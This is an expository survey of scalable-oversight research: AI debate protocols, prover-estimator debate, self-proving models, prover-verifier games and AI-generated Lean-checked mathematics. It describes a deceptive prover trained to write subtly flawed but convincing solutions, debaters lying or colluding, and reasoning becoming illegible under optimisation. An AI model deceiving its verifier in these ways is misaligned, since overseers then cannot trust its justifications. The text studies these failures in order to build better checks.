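Small errors in many estimates can add up, so the work required depends on how sensitive the procedure is to them. Let K be a number such that changing every human probability by at most 0.01 changes the probability of the final answer by at most K × 0.01. The judge then needs a number of human answers proportional to K², and the honest debaters' time is proportional to K²T log T. If K stays constant, the number of human answers doesn't grow with the length of the procedure.

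But a constant number can still be large. With the constants in the published protocol and K = 1, the judge would have to put the disputed step to about 20 million people, because it must detect errors as small as 1/600. For a procedure of a million steps, each honest debater would simulate about 80 million human answers per step. A sharper analysis might reduce these numbers considerably, and the computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

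### What the honest debaters must be able to do

The protocol assumes that the debaters can predict human answers accurately. During training, only the judge's questions go to real people, while the debaters rely on what they have learned about human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if the people themselves are wrong about some questions.

The procedure must also be short enough to write out in steps that people can judge. An AI system may reach an answer quickly using concepts that people don't have, and spelling out that reasoning for a layperson may take far too long. The 2023 protocol can't help in such cases. It can handle questions where Alice first has to propose a solution, such as a research plan, but the stated amount of computation then covers only defending the plan, not finding it.

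*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts everything the judge has to read, not just the human answers. For a circuit with s gates, Alice writes down every gate's value and Bob names a faulty gate. The judge reads that gate's number and the claimed values of the gate and its two inputs, which take at most log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 33 for a billion gates.

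The same idea works for every debate with a polynomial-time judge. Alice also writes out the judge's computation, and Bob points to an error in it. The judge then has to read only O(log n) bits, even for problems in PSPACE. This is close to the minimum, because a judge must read at least log₂ n bits if the answer depends on all n bits of the input. The debaters only have to evaluate the gates in the circuit debate, but the PSPACE result assumes they have unlimited computing power. Whether it also holds for debaters with limited power is still open.

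### Estimating probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Writing out the whole argument gives up the main advantage of the original game, in which the debaters explore only a small part of it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep that advantage by no longer requiring Bob to find the flaw. Each round has three steps:

1. Alice, the prover, splits the current claim into subclaims.
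2. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and states a different probability, which commits her to saying that Bob's was too high or too low.

The debate continues with that subclaim until a person can judge it. Alice's final score lies between −1 and 1, and Bob's score is the negative of Alice's.

A simplified scoring rule shows why this helps against obfuscation. If Alice says Bob's probability was too low, she scores 1 minus that probability if the subclaim is true, and loses that probability if it is false. If she says it was too high, the signs reverse. Suppose she again claims that RSA-2048 is prime and splits this into two claims about ranges of factors. Bob knows exactly one is false, so he can give each a probability of ½ without factoring the number. If Alice doesn't know which range contains the factor, she is as likely to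 gain ½ as to lose it, and her average score is 0.

If Alice did know the factor, she could win by betting on the right range. Bob therefore needs roughly as much computing power as Alice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every fixed Alice there is a suitable Bob who needs not much more computation than she does. They construct him by repeatedly playing Alice against herself.

### Why a correct argument can still lose

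The same strategy lets Bob resist some correct arguments. Suppose Alice's conclusion requires 1,000 subclaims to all be true, and they are. Bob can give each subclaim a probability of 99.9% and still maintain that the conclusion is false, because these probabilities are consistent with exactly one subclaim being false without Bob knowing which. Whichever subclaim Alice picks, she can show only that Bob's estimate was off by 0.001.

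Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest prover's argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims must not change the conclusion much. Suppose the conclusion needs only 600 out of 1,000 tests to succeed, and all 1,000 do. If Bob lowers each probability to 99%, he predicts ten failures on average. The chance of more than 400 failures is then at most 10/400, or 2.5%, however the failures depend on one another. To deny the conclusion, Bob must give many tests much lower probabilities, and Alice can then win by picking one of them.

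An earlier version of the paper defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the others, and its main theorem contained an error. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and fixed it by using the probability of each subclaim on its own. The corrected version is from July 2026.

An honest prover with a stable argument wins against any estimator if she can solve the subproblems she creates. An honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, even if the argument is unstable. The protocol rejects a true claim if the prover can't find a stable argument for it. This protects the judge from false claims, but it could exclude a lot of useful reasoning. For example, one wrong line can invalidate a long mathematical proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply that people should distrust arguments that depend on the exact combination of many imprecise judgements.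 This reply is convincing for a legal opinion, but less so for a proof whose steps are precise.

The theorem also doesn't show that training will find the right estimator. Bob's construction starts from a fixed Alice, whereas in practice both systems would probably learn at the same time. Even with the theorem, knowing the true answer isn't enough for the honest prover to win if every explanation of it leads to subclaims that she can't settle.

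### Is the second debater necessary?

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two systems of equal ability, at least one of which is truthful. Irving and colleagues had already warned that if one debater is much stronger than the other, it may be able to lie in ways the other can't refute, and they suggested using the same network for both sides. In the 2023 protocol, the honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. But the protocol still needs an honest debater who can carry out the whole procedure. If both systems support the same false answer, neither points out the error.

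Chen and colleagues therefore return to a single prover. They show that this works if the computation is robust, meaning that its output stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. Suppose changing up to 1% of the human answers doesn't change the output. The prover predicts all the answers, and the verifier compares 500 random predictions with what people actually say. If more than 1% of the predictions are wrong, the verifier finds a wrong one with probability above 99%. Otherwise, the wrong predictions don't affect the output.

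The prover also has to show that it used these answers correctly, using techniques from doubly efficient proofs. When later questions depend on earlier answers, it first sends checksums of the answers so that it can't change them afterward. The honest prover runs in polynomial time. If the argument only has to be sound against cheating provers with limited computing power, the number of human answers the verifier needs depends only on how robust the computation is, not on how many answers the computation uses.

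Chen and colleagues argue that computations based on human judgement should be robust anyway, because people make mistakes. Asking several people and taking the majority answer often makes these computations more robust, but this doesn't work for every computation. If the output is whether an odd number of 10,000 people answered "yes", a single changed answer reverses it. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method works for all computations with an oracle. With two debaters, an honest opponent can point to the one false answer, and the judge only has to ask that person.

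## Language models that must justify their answers

In each of the protocols so far, the designers worked out what the honest prover should do. A language model has to learn this during training, and it may end up answering questions correctly more often than it can justify its answers to a checker. Researchers can measure this difference, which is analogous to the gap between deciding and proving. But the theorems about that gap concern every possible prover, while the measurement describes one trained model on a sample of questions. Better training might eliminate the difference, so even a large one doesn't show that justifications are inherently harder to compute than answers.

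### Proving a greatest common divisor

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) defines a self-proving model as one that gives an answer and then convinces a fixed verifier that the answer is correct. The verifier is an ordinary program that people wrote and proved sound. The guarantee for an honest prover is weaker, because a trained model can't be expected to succeed on every question. Amit and colleagues therefore measure a model's verifiability, the probability that it convinces the verifier of its own answer to a question drawn from a given distribution.

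A model can't prove many more answers than it gets right. If the verifier accepts wrong answers with probability at most s, a model with verifiability β answers correctly with probability at least β − s. For example, if β is 96% and s is 1%, at least 95% of its answers are correct. But a model that answers 95% of questions correctly may be unable to prove any of its answers.

Amit and colleagues tested this on greatest common divisors. The greatest common divisor of 91 and 35 is 7, and a prover can show this by giving the numbers 2 and −5. The verifier checks that 2·91 − 5·35 = 7 and that 7 divides both 91 and 35. Any common divisor of 91 and 35 also divides 2·91 − 5·35, so none can be larger than 7. Every pair of positive whole numbers has such a proof, and no wrong answer passes the check, so s is 0.

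Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly divides and keeps the remainder, can find these two coefficients along with the divisor with little extra computation. Proving is therefore no harder than deciding here by the standards of complexity theory, and the verifier could even find the divisor without the prover. Any gap between a model's ability to find the divisor and its ability to prove its answer comes from what the model has learned.

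The model was a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, with 6.3 million parameters. Amit and colleagues trained it on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 in several ways:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Examples of proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Examples of proofs, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples of proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

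Suppose a user asks the model in the second row about 1,000 pairs. It answers 988 correctly and proves 603 of those answers. The user can rely on these 603, but the verifier rejects the other 397, of which 385 are right and 12 are wrong. If the model is trained with intermediate steps, only 40 answers remain unproved.

The answers are probably easier to guess than the proofs. For large random numbers, the greatest common divisor is 1 about 61% of the time, so a program that always answers 1 is right that often. No single pair of coefficients works nearly as often. The base also matters. Amit and colleagues wrote the numbers in base 210, which is 2·3·5·7, because earlier work had found that transformers learn greatest common divisors better in bases with many prime factors. In that base, the last digit alone shows whether a number is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. It doesn't give the coefficients,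 although bases with more prime factors did improve the proofs by a few percentage points.

### Two ways to train a self-proving model

In transcript learning, the first training method, the model learns to reproduce the prover's messages, token by token, from conversations that the verifier has accepted. For greatest common divisors, the conversation is a single message from the prover, and Euclid's algorithm generates the examples.

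The second method, reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, needs no example proofs. The model generates an answer and a proof, and if the verifier accepts them, the training program adjusts the model to make that output more likely. Rejected attempts don't change the model, so it has to succeed occasionally from the start. Amit and colleagues began with a model trained by transcript learning that could prove fewer than half its answers. Verifier feedback then took four million training steps, compared with 100,000 for transcript learning.

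Training worked best when the example proofs included the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm before the coefficients. The model left these steps out of what it sent to the verifier. The trained models did more than carry out the steps they had seen, since they also proved some answers that take more steps than any example had shown.

This result also shows the limits of the theory behind the method. Amit and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions that real neural networks don't satisfy, that transcript learning succeeds if the number of examples grows with the square of the length of the prover's messages. Doubling the length therefore quadruples the number of examples needed for this guarantee. In the experiment, however, the longer texts with intermediate steps were much easier to learn from.

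Training examples may be hard to obtain if no efficient honest prover exists. Sometimes one can start with the proof and construct a question to fit it. Suppose a model must learn to factor p − 1 for a given prime p. This is generally infeasible when p is large, but one can choose the factors first, for instance 2, 3 and 7. Their product is 42, and 43 is prime, so 43 becomes the question and the three factors become the proof. Amit and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may learn patterns of the construction that don't carry over to other questions.

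### Training a model to convince a smaller one

A self-proving model needs a verifier that someone can write down, and nobody can write a reliable program that checks ordinary prose explanations. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, therefore trained the verifier as well. Their prover was a large language model that wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and their verifier was a much smaller model from the same GPT-4 family. Training went through several rounds:

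1. The verifier learns to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones, using a mixture of solutions from earlier provers.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and in the deceptive role for convincing solutions that are wrong.
3. The new solutions go into the verifier's training material for the next round.

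The problems had known answers, so a program could tell which solutions were correct by comparing the final answer.

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, used several methods for each problem and eventually became largely unintelligible. As training went on, people given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate, so the prover's written reasoning no longer worked as a justification.

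Solutions from the helpful prover stayed readable. By the end of training, people judged them about as accurately as they judged the original model's solutions. The helpful prover solved more problems than the original model but fewer than the prover trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax.

The size of this loss of accuracy may depend on the training method. One network played both the helpful and the deceptive role, and its accuracy in the helpful role fell towards the end of each round, possibly because it was also learning to deceive. The model also had to use the same text to work out the answer and to convince the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues suggest letting the model reason in any form and then write a separate proof for the verifier. This might avoid the loss of accuracy, though writing the proof would take additional computation.

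The deceptive prover's mistakes became subtler over the rounds. In a later solution, for example, the only flaw was an incorrect translation of words into equations. People also detected fewer of the wrong solutions as training progressed, but this is weaker evidence than the results for the helpful prover because it comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed.

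The verifier had to be smaller than the prover, but not too small. A verifier with one ten-thousandth of the prover's training computation made training unstable. One with the same amount as the prover didn't become harder to fool, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes too easily. Between these extremes, larger verifiers were harder to fool. After the first round, none of three kinds of attack fooled a verifier with one hundredth of the prover's computation within 8,000 training steps. A verifier with one thousandth remained vulnerable until the last of the five rounds.

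These tests show that particular attacks failed within a particular amount of training, but they don't establish soundness. The problems were also simple enough for a person to judge in 45 seconds, and a model that writes clear solutions to such problems may still write research proofs that nobody can follow.

### Letting the verifier ask questions

Kirchner and colleagues' prover sends a single message, as in a proof with an ordinary witness. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) studies neural networks that exchange several messages. In its main example, a weak but trusted model has to decide whether a program meets a specification written in plain language, and it can question a stronger model about parts of the program. Hammond and Adam-Day tested their protocols on this task and on a small version of graph isomorphism.

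In the ideal case, the format of the conversation determines which problems the verifier can check. As before, a single message lets it check problems in NP, and a longer conversation or a debate lets it check problems in PSPACE. With two provers who can't communicate, it can check all of NEXP, the class of languages whose members have witnesses of up to exponential length. Hammond and Adam-Day also give versions of these protocols in which the verifier learns nothing except whether the claim is true. These results assume the best possible strategies, which training may not produce.

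Training can also have the wrong objective, because it normally maximises a verifier's average accuracy. If 99% of the training programs are correct, the verifier can score 99% by accepting everything, including the faulty 1%. A guarantee like soundness would require minimising the verifier's error on its worst input, which is much harder to estimate from a sample.

Whether optimal play gives a valid proof system also depends on the game. Kirchner and colleagues prove that a solution of their game corresponds to a complete and sound proof system if the prover can be any deterministic function. Hammond and Adam-Day analyse the earlier single-message game by Cem Anil and colleagues, which inspired Kirchner's. They show that without certain restrictions on the players, neither an optimal strategy nor a valid proof system guarantees the other in that game.

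Both groups train the verifier on questions with known answers. This works for school mathematics, but when people can't answer a question, they have nothing to compare the solutions with. Experiments also suggest that training a single prover to persuade may not help. Hammond and Adam-Day cite a study by Samuel Arnesen and colleagues in which training the provers made the verifier more accurate in debates, but not when a single prover argued for an assigned answer.

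### Right answers and full proofs in mathematics

A program can mark a final answer by comparing it with the correct one, but marking a proof means checking every step. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Ivo Petrov and colleagues gave leading language models the problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad and had experts grade the full solutions. Models that did well in competitions marked only by final answers received low scores.

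A model asked which positive whole numbers n make 2ⁿ − 1 a multiple of 7 might try the numbers up to 12, see that 3, 6, 9 and 12 work, and answer "the multiples of 3". This is correct, but it is only a good guess. The proof is that 2³ = 8 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7, so the remainders of 2ⁿ repeat in the order 2, 4, 1.

A correct answer can lack an accepted proof for other reasons. The model may have good grounds for its answer but fail to find a complete proof, in which case more computation may help. Or it may have a valid proof that is too long or obscure for the checker, so that a clearer proof or a stronger checker is needed. More attempts may also produce a proof of an answer that began as a lucky guess, but the original answer gave the user no reason to expect one. A failed check doesn't show which of these has happened. Length can't have been the problem for the 385 correct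 but unproved greatest common divisors, because the verifier could check any valid proof in a few operations.

The poor results on olympiad proofs soon became outdated. In July 2025, OpenAI reported that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, three former medallists graded its written proofs, which earned 35 of 42 points. The model worked under the competition's time limits and without tools. It gave no answer to the sixth problem, and members of the OpenAI team told Scientific American that this was progress. Saying that no proof has been found is more useful to a checker than giving a persuasive argument with a hidden gap.

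Solutions get harder to check as the problems get harder. In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that the correctness of proofs for such problems is hard to establish without expert review.

Language models can check proofs, but their verdicts may vary. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports how often each of two openly available models gave the same verdict every time it graded the same proof. Unanimous verdicts slowly became rarer as the number of repetitions rose from one to seven. Some decline is unavoidable, since each repetition is another chance to disagree. Even a unanimous verdict may be wrong, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

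### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs so that a computer can check every step. A Lean proof is a witness in the usual sense, and it can be checked without trusting whoever wrote it. The checker can handle long proofs much more easily than a person can, but the prover has to spell out steps that a mathematician would leave to the reader.

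In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results on problems that had been open for at least ten years, found by an internal version of its model Astra. Quartz (2026) reports that the manuscript was 249 pages long and that all ten proofs had complete Lean versions, with no "sorry", the word that marks a missing step in Lean. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost about $2,000 (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). This is about $200 per result and excludes the later work of preparing the manuscripts and writing the Lean proofs.

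In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* gives OpenAI's figures of about 88 hours to develop the solution and 17 hours to formalise and verify it. Formalising and verifying the solution therefore added about a fifth to the development time. These figures compare an informal proof with a formal one, rather than an answer with a proof, because an open problem has no known answer to check a guess against and the 88 hours already included finding an argument. Hours also don't measure computation, so the added time is not quite a prover overhead.

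On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with an announcement called *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They cover 372 families of results, which may each contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family has one main result, about 156 main results had formal proofs and 216 did not. OpenAI warned that some results without Lean proofs might contain errors, and promised to add more formal proofs later.

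Within a day, a sign error turned up that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting claims. A complete Lean proof can't contain an invalid step like the one caused by the sign error. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

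### What the proofs cost and who can read them

According to OpenAI, a result took an average of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most intensive public service at the time. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* applies this average to the results OpenAI selected for publication. Its count of 719 excludes the three withdrawn manuscripts. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems in all. If every attempt had taken three hours, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each family of results.

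The unsuccessful attempts would help show how often a model fails to find a proof. Sutherland has called on OpenAI to publish the problems its model couldn't solve. Without them, nobody outside the company can tell whether the failures were concentrated in certain areas or whether the model wrote convincing but false proofs that OpenAI discarded.

Checking the manuscripts without Lean proofs takes experts a lot of time. The list of abstracts alone runs to about 40 pages. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty papers close to his own field and found seven of them relevant, and only one had a formal proof. Some readers also found the writing poor, and one mathematician couldn't understand the paper on a favourite problem. For such readers, even a valid proof may fail as a justification. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*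 reports that OpenAI edited at least one paper, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, by hand to make it easier to read.

Lean checks that a proof's conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions in the file, but a person still has to check that these express the intended problem. If a formal statement accidentally assumes that a number is even, the proof doesn't cover odd numbers. Readers also have to judge whether the result is new and whether it matters.

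A formal proof also doesn't show how the model found it. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single agent responding to a single prompt. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the company didn't release the prompts or the computing time for individual problems. Sutherland said that such claims should be considered unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can reproduce the results. A cryptographic proof of inference could establish which model and prompt produced a manuscript.
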